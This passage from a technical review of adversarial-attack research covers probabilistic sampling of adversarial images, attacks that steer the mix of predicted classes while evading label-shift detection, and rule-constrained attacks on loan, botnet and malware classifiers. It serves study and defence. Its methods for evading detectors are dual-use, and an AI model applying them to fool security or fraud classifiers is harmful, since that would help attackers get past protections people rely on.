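JMA lets the attacker choose the labels but not their probabilities. The output that needs the smallest perturbation lies on the edge of the target's region, so a one-hot classifier may give the target barely more probability than the runner-up. In the two-label example, this output gives "car" a probability of 0.5 and "road" 0.65, neither of which the attacker chose. The attacker can require a larger lead by tightening the conditions in b, which has the same effect as raising κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack. A fixed soft target determines every difference between the logits, so it would leave JMA almost nothing to optimise.

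## Sampling from a probability density in place of two fixed bounds

A search with two fixed bounds accepts any image that satisfies both and rejects all others, even those that narrowly miss. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) instead grades every possible image by a probability density, which is high if the image is close to the benign example and the classifier favours the target label. It then draws images at random from that density.

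### From two bounds to a density

The density is

p(x) ∝ exp(−c1 · d(x, x_d)) · exp(−c2 · f(x, t)),

where f is a loss that is low when the classifier favours the target label t, and c1 and c2 are positive weights. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Three steps lead from the hard bounds to this formula:

1. Give each condition a factor that is 1 if the image meets it and 0 if not. The product is 1 on the feasible set and 0 elsewhere, so sampling from it means picking a feasible image at random.
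2. Replace each factor with an exponential that falls gradually. An image slightly too far from x_d is then less likely, but not impossible.
3. Multiply the exponentials. Their exponents add up, so the density is proportional to exp(−(c1 · d + c2 · f)).

The most probable image is therefore the one that minimises the weighted sum c1 · d + c2 · f. Carlini and Wagner minimise such a sum, and so does BOSS, with its weight λ. If f is the cross-entropy, the second factor of the density is p_t to the power c2, where p_t is the probability of the target class. With c2 = 10, an image with p_t = 0.9 has 357 times the density of an equally distant image with p_t = 0.5.

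The sampler no longer guarantees either condition, because a very small distance can make up for a wrong label, and a very low loss can make up for a large distance. The density also exists when the feasible set is empty, so the sampler returns samples even when no input meets both bounds. The attacker still has to compute d and D for each sample and discard those that violate either bound.

The two-variable model shows how often samples fail. Its logit for class A is 2x1 + x2, and the benign example (−1, 0) has label B. Suppose the attacker wants label A within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. Let d be the squared ℓ2 distance, let f be minus the logit, and set both weights to 2. The density is a Gaussian centred on (0, 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each variable. The centre has label A and is close enough, but only 39% of samples meet both conditions. About 32% are close enough but keep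 label B, 28% have label A but are too far away, and 0.3% fail both conditions.

Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the centre unchanged and raises the share of feasible samples to about 91%. The minimiser of the weighted sum depends only on the ratio of the weights, but the sampling distribution also depends on their size.

### Langevin sampling

Drawing directly from this density is impractical when f contains a neural network. Langevin sampling produces approximate draws by repeating the update

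x_new = x − (ε²/2) · ∇(c1 · d + c2 · f) + ε · noise,

with a fresh random number for every pixel, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without the noise, this is gradient descent on the weighted sum. The noise keeps the image moving, so it wanders around and spends more time where the weighted sum is low. After enough steps, the chance of finding it in any region approaches the probability that the density assigns to that region. Pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 are cut off after each step.

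Zhang, Zhang and Wischik use an existing convergence theorem to show that the process leads to the product density. This holds in the long run, but a short run can stay near one low point and miss others. The noise also has to match the step size, because much weaker noise would turn the method back into ordinary gradient descent. With ε = 0.1, the update multiplies the gradient by 0.005 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

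### Gaussian and learned distances

If d is the squared ℓ2 distance, the first factor is a Gaussian centred on the benign image, with variance 1/(2 · c1) for every pixel value. The ℓ1 distance gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

In high dimensions, hardly any samples lie near the peak. For a digit image with 784 pixels, c1 = 50 gives each pixel a standard deviation of 0.1. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, almost all samples from the Gaussian factor lie at an ℓ2 distance of 2.6 to 3.0 from the benign image. An input bound of 2.5 would exclude practically all of them, although the density is highest at distance zero.

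The first factor can be any distribution concentrated on images that resemble x_d, whether defined by a distance formula or learned by a generative model. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik fit such a model to each benign image in one of two ways.

For handwritten digits, they choose changes that they believe preserve the digit, such as shifting, rotating, scaling and smoothly warping it. They apply random versions of these changes to the benign image and train an energy-based model on the results. This model assigns each image a number called the energy, and the density is proportional to exp(−energy). The energy therefore replaces c1 · d in the Langevin update. Moving a digit sideways can now raise the energy only slightly, even though it produces a large ℓ2 distance.

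For photographs, the attack takes a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many denoising steps, and trains it further on the benign image alone. At each step, the attack estimates the finished image, computes the classifier's loss on that estimate and shifts the step in the direction that lowers the loss. Starting from a partly noised copy of the benign image preserves more of its content.

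### Results on digits and photographs

The digit experiment used 200 images and the nine wrong labels for each, so every method produced 1,800 adversarial examples. The attacked network had been trained to resist adversarial examples. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik tuned each method so that about 90% of its images still showed the original digit, which they checked with five human annotators. The last two columns of the table show transfer, the share of images that also fool networks the attack did not use.

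| Attack | People read the original digit | Attacked network | Same design, ordinary training | Certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 88.4% | 25.3% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Density with Gaussian distance | 89.3% | 30.2% | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| Spatial attack | 90.1% | 29.4% | 16.3% | 20.8% |
| Density with learned distance | 92.6% | 100% | 61.4% | 39.2% |

The 100% is a result of filtering, because the learned-distance method discards every sample that fails to get the target label. It then keeps the samples that a second classifier gives the highest probability of being the original digit, and picks those with the lowest energy.

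Filtering may also explain much of the advantage in transfer. The Gaussian version fooled the attacked network in 30.2% of cases and the ordinary network in 17.4%. If every image that fooled the ordinary network also fooled the attacked one, keeping only the images that fooled the attacked network would have raised the transfer rate to 58%, close to the 61.4% for the learned distance. The same calculation for the certified defence gives 41%, slightly more than the learned distance achieved. These are upper limits, but a fair comparison would have filtered both versions.

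On ImageNet, the attack used the gradients of a ResNet-50 to alter 1,000 photographs, and any wrong label counted as a success. Annotators saw each original next to its altered version and had ten seconds to pick the one a computer had modified. As in the study by Xu and colleagues, a score of 50% would mean that people couldn't tell the two apart. NCF and cAdv are attacks that change colours, and c is the weight on the classifier's loss.

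| Attack | ResNet-50 | Average of eight other networks | Original picked as the modified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.2% | 66.2% | 2.6% |
| cAdv | 93.3% | 55.2% | 16.9% |
| Learned distance, c = 5 | 84.5% | 51.6% | 31.2% |
| Learned distance, c = 20 | 91.3% | 59.6% | 25.4% |

Raising c makes the attack more effective and the changes easier to notice, much as loosening an input bound does. The images made with the learned distance were the hardest to spot, but people still identified most of them. Their answers, like the ratings in *SCOOTER*, show whether an image looks modified but not whether it still shows the same object.

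### From one image to a concept

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, fit the generative model to a set of images of one concept, such as a particular corgi. An adversarial example can then be a new picture of that corgi in a different pose and place. The input condition becomes resemblance to the concept instead of to a single benign example. The single-image method is the special case in which the set contains one image.

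Their motivation is that the two factors of the density may barely overlap. A classifier seldom labels images close to one photograph of a corgi as a hamster, but it does give that label to some of the possible pictures of the corgi. The paper proves that spreading out the distance distribution reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the victim distribution (the second factor of the density) to the distance distribution, as long as samples from the victim distribution lie farther from the centre on average. It then estimates the divergence in the opposite direction, which the theorem doesn't cover. The average was lower with the concept than with one image for all 26 concepts tested, but for a toy bear, the spread across target classes was three times the average difference.

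The experiments used 26 animals, toys and everyday objects. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues had five or six photographs of each and added 30 generated images with varied poses and backgrounds. Pairing each of the 26 with 30 target classes gave 780 attacks per method. The density methods drew ten samples for each attack and kept the one in which the classifier ranked the target highest. To break ties, a conservative rule picked the sample with the lowest target probability, and an aggressive rule picked the one with the highest.

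| Attack | Target ranked first by ResNet-50 | Target in top five of DenseNet-161 | People see the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1.2% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| ACA | 6.0% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 7.4% | 75.8% |
| Density around one image | 59.2% | 4.0% | 80.4% |
| Concept, conservative | 97.8% | 3.9% | 96.5% |
| Concept, aggressive | 97.8% | 11.5% | 88.1% |

With only one sample per attack, the concept version succeeded in 81.4% of cases and the single-image version in 26.0%, so filtering does not explain the gain. If every single-image attack had the same 26% chance on each draw, ten draws would produce a success 95% of the time, but the measured rate was 59.2%. Some combinations of image and target must therefore be nearly impossible, so more samples help little with them. Widening the distance distribution makes many of these combinations possible.

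The attack also worked on other networks when it could use their gradients. It succeeded in 94.2% of cases on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 85.5% on a vision transformer, the lowest rate among the five networks tested.

The examples transferred poorly to networks the attack had not used. Even DenseNet-161, the most vulnerable of these, ranked the target label first for only 2.8% of the aggressive examples. Choosing between the two rules involves a similar trade-off to choosing δ_c, since the aggressive examples transfer better but preserve the concept less often.

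Fitting the model takes about eight hours per concept on one high-end graphics card, compared with 20 minutes for the single-image version. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues move further from the benign image by generating adversarial examples from written instructions.

### Whether a learned distance preserves meaning

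A generative model can give a high density to images that people would call different from the original, and an attack may exploit such errors, as it can exploit errors in LPIPS. For example, an energy-based model trained on a 6 rotated by up to 180 degrees would give a high density to a 9. The classifier would correctly label that image a 9, but the attack would count the label as a success.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik treat the subjectivity of similarity as a feature of their method, because users choose the transformations they believe preserve meaning. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues likewise let the user define a concept by choosing its images. They defend their low transfer rates by arguing that attacks with high rates often add visible features of the target class. They rule out adding such features because it would change the object's identity.

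This answer settles who defines similarity, but only human checks can show whether the model has learned that definition, and their results depend on the instructions. In the concept study, annotators had to answer "no" if a clear difference in colour affected recognition, and to ignore added or missing accessories. The instructions did not count a new background as a difference. These rules suit an attack that changes poses and backgrounds, and they penalise NCF, which changes colours. NCF had the lowest human score but the highest CLIP similarity. The single-image version also had a higher CLIP score than either concept version, although the paper describes its own method as better on these measures.

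Even under those rules, people rejected 3.5% of the conservative examples and 11.9% of the aggressive ones. A minimum density could replace δ_s, but a model's likelihood also reflects texture and other details unrelated to meaning. When estimating divergences, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues correct for such details by subtracting the log-likelihood under the original, more general model.

### Training a classifier on sampled examples

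Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use the density for defence by training the network on samples from it. They accept any wrong label, so the second factor becomes exp(c2 · f(x, y)), which rises with the loss on the true label y. The distance is Gaussian.

The goal is probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations that leave an image correctly classified. This share can be very high even when the feasible set is not empty, because adversarial examples may be extremely rare among random perturbations. A theorem links the share to the average loss. A misclassified input has a true-label probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the average loss over random perturbations is 0.2, at most 0.2/0.693, or 29%, of them can cause an error.

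The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The projected gradient attack used an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. MART is an earlier form of adversarial training.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Robustness to random perturbations, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| MART | 78.6% | 51.3% | 78.3% |
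| Probabilistic | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |

Probabilistic training reduced errors under random perturbations, but a deliberate search for adversarial examples succeeded more often against this network than against the other two adversarially trained networks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir regard this as the expected result of giving less weight to extreme cases. It is a worse result for someone asking whether an adversarial example exists within a bound.

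The settings also differ from the theory. With c1 = 0.3, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.29, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so true samples from the density would look mostly like noise. The training algorithm avoids this because it adds far too little noise for Langevin sampling. With its step size of 0.3, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 0.77, but the algorithm uses 0.001. The method is therefore close to gradient descent on the weighted sum.

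Extreme cases also get only slightly less weight. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(−0.001 · loss), so an example with a loss of 5 counts 0.5% less than one with a loss of 0. On CIFAR-100, removing these weights lowered robustness to random perturbations from 67.1% to 64.0% for the larger network. Such small differences in weight are unlikely to explain that drop, and much of it may be ordinary variation between training runs.

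## Reaching a desired mix of predicted classes over many inputs

BOSS, JMA and the sampling methods all apply their criteria to one altered input at a time. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) instead aim to make the classifier predict each class, over many inputs, with a frequency the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker might want a voice assistant to recognize 30% of all commands as "stop" and 5% as "go". Each altered input must still stay close to its own benign example.

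### Class frequencies and single-input probabilities

Suppose a classifier has two classes, "yes" and "no", and the attacker alters 100 recordings. If (0.5, 0.5) is the desired distribution for a single input, the model must give each class a probability of about 0.5 on every recording. A target mix of (0.5, 0.5) instead requires the model to label 50 recordings "yes" and 50 "no", and it can be 99% confident in each label.

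An attack can meet either condition without meeting the other. If the model gives every recording the probabilities (0.51, 0.49), each output is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the desired distribution. But all 100 predicted labels are then "yes", so the mix of labels is (1, 0).

One reason to control the mix is that ordinary attacks can produce a skewed one, which a defender could notice by counting labels. *Almost for Free* (2026) used image filters for an untargeted attack on a ResNet that classifies ImageNet photographs. An even spread would give each of the 1,000 classes 0.1% of the labels. With mild distortion, 39.1% of the successful examples were classified as "window screen". With stronger distortion, 20.1% were classified as "swing", and none of the five most common labels was in the top five under mild distortion.

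Some systems exist only to produce these counts. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes "classify and count", which labels every item in a collection and reports the share of each class. Someone attacking such a system cares about the shares rather than any single label. Vadillo and colleagues add that some classifiers update their assumed class frequencies after every prediction, so an attacker could make those frequencies less accurate.

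### Reachable classes and the transition matrix

A class is reachable from an input if a targeted attack finds an altered version, within the input bound δ_s, that the model assigns to that class. The original class always counts as reachable. Reachability depends on both the attack and the bound.

The attacker chooses target classes with a transition matrix T. Its entry t_ij is the probability of aiming an input of class i at class j. If p is the original mix and q is the target mix, the matrix must satisfy pT = q, which means that for every class j,

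p_1 t_1j + p_2 t_2j + … + p_k t_kj = q_j.

An attacker has 100 inputs, of which 50 are A, 30 are B and 20 are C. The attacker wants the classifier to predict 20 A, 30 B and 50 C, with every prediction wrong. The matrix below achieves this, with the number of inputs in brackets.

| Original class | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50) | 0 | 0.4 (20) | 0.6 (30) |
| B (30) | 1/3 (10) | 0 | 2/3 (20) |
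| C (20) | 0.5 (10) | 0.5 (10) | 0 |
| New total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Other matrices give the same totals. For example, the attacker could send all 20 Cs to A and adjust the other two rows. Some target mixes require a few labels to stay correct. If the attacker wanted 90 Cs, only 80 could come from the As and Bs, so at least 10 of the original Cs would have to keep their label.

The matrix also depends on the original mix. If the three classes were equally common, the same matrix would produce 28% A, 30% B and 42% C.

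For each new input, the attack then takes three steps:

1. Run the targeted attack towards every class and record which classes are reachable.
2. Take the matrix row for the input's original class, set the entries for unreachable classes to zero and divide the others by their sum.
3. Draw a class at random with these probabilities and return the altered input for that class.

If an input can reach only its own class and the matrix gives that class a probability of 0, the published pseudocode divides by zero in step 2. Presumably the input then stays unchanged. The attacker can get the same probabilities with fewer attacks by drawing a class first, attacking towards it, and redrawing from the remaining classes if the attack fails.

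Step 2 can make the final mix miss the target. Suppose that half of the As can reach B but not C, and that every other change is possible. Those 25 As all become B, while the other 25 split into 10 Bs and 15 Cs. The final mix is 20 A, 45 B and 35 C, which is far from the target. The attacker could reach the target within the same bound by sending the 25 As that can reach C to C and the other 25 to B. The attacker would then send 25 Bs to C and 5 to A, and 15 Cs to A and 5 to B.

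### Four linear programs for the matrix

The condition pT = q and the requirement that each row of T adds up to 1 are both linear in the entries of T, so a linear program can choose T. All four methods that Vadillo and colleagues propose minimise the diagonal of T, which holds the probabilities of keeping the original label. They differ in how they use reachability, which the attacker measures beforehand by attacking a sample of inputs.

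- **Method 1** knows only the original mix. It also rewards small positive probabilities, up to 0.01, for every change of class, so that a row offers alternatives when some classes are unreachable.
- **Method 2** knows what share of each class can reach each other class, and uses this share as an upper limit on t_ij. Since these limits often rule out every matrix, the method relaxes them by allowing the program to exceed them at a cost.
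- **Method 3** scales the same measurements so that each row adds up to 1, then multiplies each entry by a number that the program chooses. The program keeps the largest multiplier small. An entry can rise well above the measured share, but a zero always stays zero.
- **Method 4** knows how often each whole set of reachable classes occurs, and chooses separate probabilities for each set. With 12 classes, this can take up to 589,824 variables, compared with a few hundred for the other methods.

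In the three-class example, half of the As can reach C, so Method 2 without relaxation limits t_AC to 0.5. The row for A could then be (0, 0.5, 0.5). This limit is still not enough, because the As that can reach C split evenly between B and C, so only about 12 of the 50 As become C.

Method 4 can express the rule that works: send an A to C whenever C is reachable. But as Vadillo and colleagues describe it, the method averages its probabilities over all the sets to get one row per class. The average is again (0, 0.5, 0.5), and step 2 causes the same error. A row of (0, 0.01, 0.99) would send almost exactly the right number of As to C. Method 3 allows such high entries, but like the other programs, it checks the mix before step 2 changes it.

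### Which mixes were possible for speech commands

Vadillo and colleagues tested the methods on one-second recordings of spoken commands, using a convolutional neural network as the classifier. The 12 classes were ten words, such as "yes" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". The original mix was equal across classes. The main attack was a targeted version of DeepFool, which takes up to 30 steps to move an input towards an estimated boundary with the target class.

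They drew 100 target mixes at random, with all possible mixes equally likely, and tried eight bounds on the ℓ2 size of the change. They used half of the 1,000 recordings per class to choose the matrix and the other half to test it, then swapped the halves. They repeated this with 50 random splits. A split counted as a success only if the program had a solution for both halves.

Methods 1, 2 and 4 had a solution every time. For Methods 1 and 2, a solution exists regardless of the attack, because setting every row of T equal to q always satisfies pT = q, and the relaxed limits in Method 2 also allow this matrix. Method 4 relied on two corrections. One gave a small probability to sets of reachable classes that never occurred in the sample, and the other assumed that every input could reach at least one wrong class.

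The table shows the share of programs that had a solution under Method 3, and under Methods 2 and 4 without these aids. The second column gives the largest share of inputs on which the attack could fool the classifier.

| Input bound | Inputs the attack could fool | Method 2, no relaxation | Method 3 | Method 4, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.9% | 0% | 38.8% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 11.5% | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
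| 0.0025 | 32.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 47.4% | 9.2% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 62.8% | 67.9% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 87.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 14.0% |
| 0.1 | 92.5% | 100% | 100% | 30.3% |
| 0.15 | 94.9% | 100% | 100% | 46.2% |

If Method 2 has no solution without relaxation, no choice of target classes can produce exactly the desired mix on the sampled inputs. Any choice that did would move at most the measured share of each class to each other class, so it would satisfy the program. But a solution doesn't guarantee success, because Method 2 can count the same input twice. For example, if half of the As can reach both B and C and the other half can reach neither, Method 2 still allows a row that moves half of the As to B and the other half to C.

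Method 4 without corrections avoids this double counting. Its program has a solution if and only if some rule for choosing among reachable classes gives the target mix on average over the sample. By that test, DeepFool could not exactly match any of the random mixes at bounds up to 0.01, and could match fewer than half of them at the largest bound.

Inputs that the attack cannot fool explain most of these failures. If 2% of all inputs are "stop" recordings that always keep their label, every attainable mix contains at least 2% "stop". Each class has such a minimum, and the minimums add up to 1 − F, where F is the share of inputs the attack can fool. With 12 classes, the fraction of all possible mixes that meet every minimum is F¹¹. This gives 0.6% at a bound of 0.01, 23% at 0.05, 42% at 0.1 and 56% at 0.15, somewhat above the shares in the last column. The remaining failures probably come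 mostly from classes that too few inputs can reach.

The share F also limits how far the mix can move. At the smallest bound, at most 3.9% of labels can change, so the total variation distance between the new mix and the original is at most 0.039. The random targets are on average 0.35 away from an equal mix.

Method 3's figures are high because it can scale entries up. If just one of 500 sampled recordings can change from "yes" to "no", the program can scale that entry up as far as necessary. It fails only when too many pairs of classes have no successful change in the sample, as often happened at the smallest bound.

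### How close the attacks came

Most target mixes could not be matched exactly, so how close the attacks came is a more useful measure. At bounds of 0.05 and above, the largest error in any class's frequency averaged less than 0.09 for Methods 2, 3 and 4. The mean error per class was about 0.03 or less. Method 3 was the most accurate and Method 1 the least.

Vadillo and colleagues call this a very high similarity, but the average class has a frequency of only 0.083. Leaving every recording unaltered would give a mean error of 0.059 and a largest error of about 0.18 for random targets of this kind. The attack's mean error of 0.03 and largest error of 0.09 are about half as large, so it moves the mix well towards the target but can still leave large errors. Random variation explains little of the error, since it would typically change a class's frequency by only 0.004 with 6,000 test recordings.

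Methods 1, 2 and 4 came within about two percentage points of the highest possible fooling rate at every bound. Method 3 was accurate but fooled fewer inputs. It fooled 87.8% at the largest bound, where 94.9% was possible, and 1.9% at the smallest, where 3.9% was possible. A likely reason is that its program minimises the largest multiplier along with the diagonal, and can keep that multiplier low by leaving some labels unchanged.

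The methods ranked the same with three other attacks, including Carlini–Wagner. The differences between them were small when the attack could reach most classes from most inputs, and larger with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that reached classes less consistently. Method 3 also needs enough recordings per class. At a bound of 0.01, it always had a solution with 50 or more per class, but only 84.6% of the time with ten and 0.8% with one.

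### Reproducing the original mix

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed can choose the original mix as the target. With three equally common classes, turning every A into B, every B into C and every C into A makes all the labels wrong without changing the counts.

Vadillo and colleagues found that this target was easiest to match at the smallest bounds, because most inputs then keep their correct label and those inputs already have roughly the right mix of classes. An attack that changed nothing would match the target perfectly, so a close match means little without the share of inputs fooled. The results at large bounds are more impressive, because the mix stayed close to the original while almost every label was wrong.

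Defenders may watch for label shift, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) describes as a change in how common the classes are while each class looks the same as before. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, more patients have the disease but its symptoms don't change. Small shifts take many predictions to detect. If a class normally makes up one-twelfth of predictions, a rise of one percentage point equals two standard errors only after about 3,000 predictions.

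In the journal version of their paper, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2023) tested their attacks against label-shift detection, using a second task, classifying the emotion in tweets. They report that the attacks can approximate a target mix without being detected. According to the accompanying code, *ACPD*, the test used 1,000 random target mixes and ran the detector on growing batches of predictions. The input distance was the edit distance between the original and altered text, scaled for length. Avoiding such a detector doesn't make any single altered input harder to spot.

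The tweets show that the approach isn't limited to audio, but both versions rely mainly on the speech experiment, which uses one network and 12 equally common classes. Vadillo and colleagues leave highly unequal classes to future work. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need a matrix with a million entries and many more sampled inputs to fill it.

The experiment also lets the attacker alter every input and assumes that the classifier labels each input correctly before it is altered. An attacker who controls only a tenth of the inputs can shift the overall mix by at most 0.1 in total variation distance, however large the input bound is.

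### One perturbation for many inputs, and fairness between groups

Vadillo and colleagues suggest looking for a single perturbation that can be added to any input and produces the target mix of classes over many inputs. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) uses a similar method for a fixed list of images, each with its own target class. He adds the same perturbation to every image and uses gradient descent to lower the average cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the targets. With a ResNet-50, 224 × 224 images and targets drawn at random from 1,000 classes, the model predicted the target class for every image in batches of up to about 160.

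Choosing the targets to match any desired mix would produce that mix over those images. But the attack fits the perturbation to known images, while a universal perturbation would have to produce the mix on new ones. The changes were also larger than the usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

Fort uses the result to estimate roughly how many separate class regions surround an image. A random perturbation would send n images to their chosen classes with probability 1/Cⁿ, where C is the number of classes. For such a perturbation to exist, there must be roughly Cⁿ regions within range, or 10³⁰⁰ for 100 images and 1,000 classes.

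Other researchers set conditions on label frequencies to make a model fairer. *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models* (2022) alters the inputs to a model already in use. One of its measures, demographic parity, requires the model to give the favourable label equally often in two groups. Rates of 30% in both groups satisfy this condition, and so do rates of 60%, so it limits the difference between the groups' label mixes without fixing either mix. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) alters inputs to push each prediction towards the true class, with the aim of reducing differences in accuracy between groups.

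## When similarity is a set of rules: financial records and reworded questions

Almost any small change to an image's pixels gives another valid image, but changing one figure in a loan record can make the record inconsistent, and changing one digit in a question can change its answer. A search over financial records or written questions therefore needs conditions that a numerical distance can't express. For tabular records, researchers have written explicit rules. For text, they have used similarity thresholds and, more recently, yes-or-no judgments from language models.

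### Rules for a valid record

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a loan application, and each column is a feature, such as the amount. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, designed a small language for stating which rows are possible. One of their rules ties together the loan amount L, the interest rate R, the number of payments T and the instalment I:

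I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. Lowering the amount to $9,900 without changing the instalment is a tiny change, but it makes the record invalid, because the instalment should be $328.82. Extending the term to 60 months and lowering the instalment to $222.44 is a much larger change, but the record stays valid.

Expressions in the language combine constants, features and the features' original values using the four arithmetic operations. A rule compares two expressions or restricts a feature to a list of values, and users can join rules with "and" or "or". To prevent an attacker from changing a feature, the user requires it to equal its original value. The language has no operator for powers, so the user has to write out (1 + R)^T in the loan formula as a product for each allowed loan term.

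Each rule then becomes a penalty that is zero only if the rule holds:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of several values | the distance from a to the nearest of them |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of their penalties |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of their penalties |

The impossible loan above has a penalty of 3.32. The total penalty has the same role as the constraint violation in the folding solver for images.

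An adversarial record must be within an ℓ2 bound of the original, have a total penalty of zero, and score below the decision threshold t for the class the attacker wants to escape, such as "rejected". With two classes, this score equals the total variation distance between the model's output distribution and a one-hot target on the other class, so t acts as δ_c.

### A gradient attack and an evolutionary search

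The gradient attack, C-PGD, is projected gradient descent on the classification loss minus the total penalty. Only the convex penalties contribute to the gradient. After each step, a repair function resets features that break the remaining rules. The projection then brings the record back within the distance bound, which can undo part of the repair.

The evolutionary search, MoEvA2, works differently:

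1. Start with many copies of the original record, which obeys every rule.
2. Combine features from pairs of records and randomly change some of the features that the attacker controls.
3. Score each record on three quantities: the model's score for the unwanted class, the distance from the original and the total penalty.
4. Keep the records that no other record beats, and return to step 2.

One record beats another if it is no worse on any of the three quantities and better on at least one. The search can therefore keep a record that fools the model but breaks a rule, along with one that obeys the rules but doesn't fool the model, and combining them may give a record that does both. The search needs no gradients, so it also works on random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

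Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on loans, botnet traffic, malware and phishing addresses. The loan data had 10 relations between features and the botnet data had 360. For each attack, the table shows the shares of original records for which it found a version that obeyed the rules, a version that fooled the model, and a version that did both.

| Model and data | Attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both |
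|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loans | Ordinary gradient attack | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| | The same, then a solver restores the rules | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.85% |
| | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Neural network, botnets | Ordinary gradient attack | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| | The same, then a solver restores the rules | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | C-PGD | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
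| Random forest, loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 61.8% | 41.5% |
| Random forest, botnets | MoEvA2 | 100% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Random forest, malware | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 39.3% |
| Random forest, phishing | MoEvA2 | 100% | 32.1% | 31.9% |

C-PGD needs a neural network, so it ran on only two of the four datasets. It succeeded on loans but failed on botnets. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the failure to the 360 relations, whose penalties pull the gradient in conflicting directions.

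The malware row shows why the conditions have to be met at the same time. For every file, the search found a version that obeyed the rules and a version that fooled the model, but for 61% of files it found no version that did both. Fixing rule violations afterwards doesn't help either. On the botnet data, the solver turned every adversarial record into a valid one, but the model then classified them all correctly.

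Simonetto and colleagues also propose a defence that adds rules. Each new yes/no feature records whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and a rule requires it to stay consistent with those two. After the networks were retrained with such features, MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.5% to 80.4% on the loan network and from 100% to 0% on the botnet network.

This probably would not stop a real attacker. If the bank computes the extra feature itself, the feature is always consistent, so the rule excludes no loan application that was possible before. The defence may work mainly by making the search harder. It may also limit other changes to the application, because switching the new feature from 0 to 1 uses up much of the allowed ℓ2 distance if the bound counts that feature.

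### What later tests of tabular models found

C-PGD's low success rate turned out to be due more to weaknesses in the solver than to the robustness of the models. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) suspected that the causes were its fixed schedule of shrinking steps and its single starting point. Their replacement, CAPGD, halves the step only when progress stalls, carries over some momentum from earlier steps, and adds a random nearby starting point. After every step, it recalculates any feature that a rule defines in terms of others, such as the instalment. A combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only where CAPGD fails.

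They tested five kinds of neural network on four datasets, with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack for six of the 20 combinations.

| Data and network | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
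| Intensive-care patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnets, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

A tester with only C-PGD would have concluded that the RLN loan model was completely robust, although almost every record the model classified correctly had a valid adversarial version nearby. CAPGD found adversarial versions of 6,597 records on which the earlier gradient attacks had failed, and it also succeeded on every record where they had succeeded.

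On the botnet data, the gradient attacks still failed in every case. Raising the distance bound made little difference, but running the evolutionary search for longer did. Two networks that had seemed fairly robust fell below 40% accuracy when the search ran twice as long, and to zero with 1,000 rounds. STG and TabTransformer withstood even the 1,000-round search, though a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial record exists.

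*TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for such models, found that ignoring the rules overstates robustness and leads to poor choices of network and defence. Robustness is overstated because these studies count an invalid record as a failed attack, so an attack that ignores the rules scores close to zero even if it fools the model every time. A tester who also ignored the rules when counting would understate robustness instead, and would call the botnet network in the first table completely defenceless.

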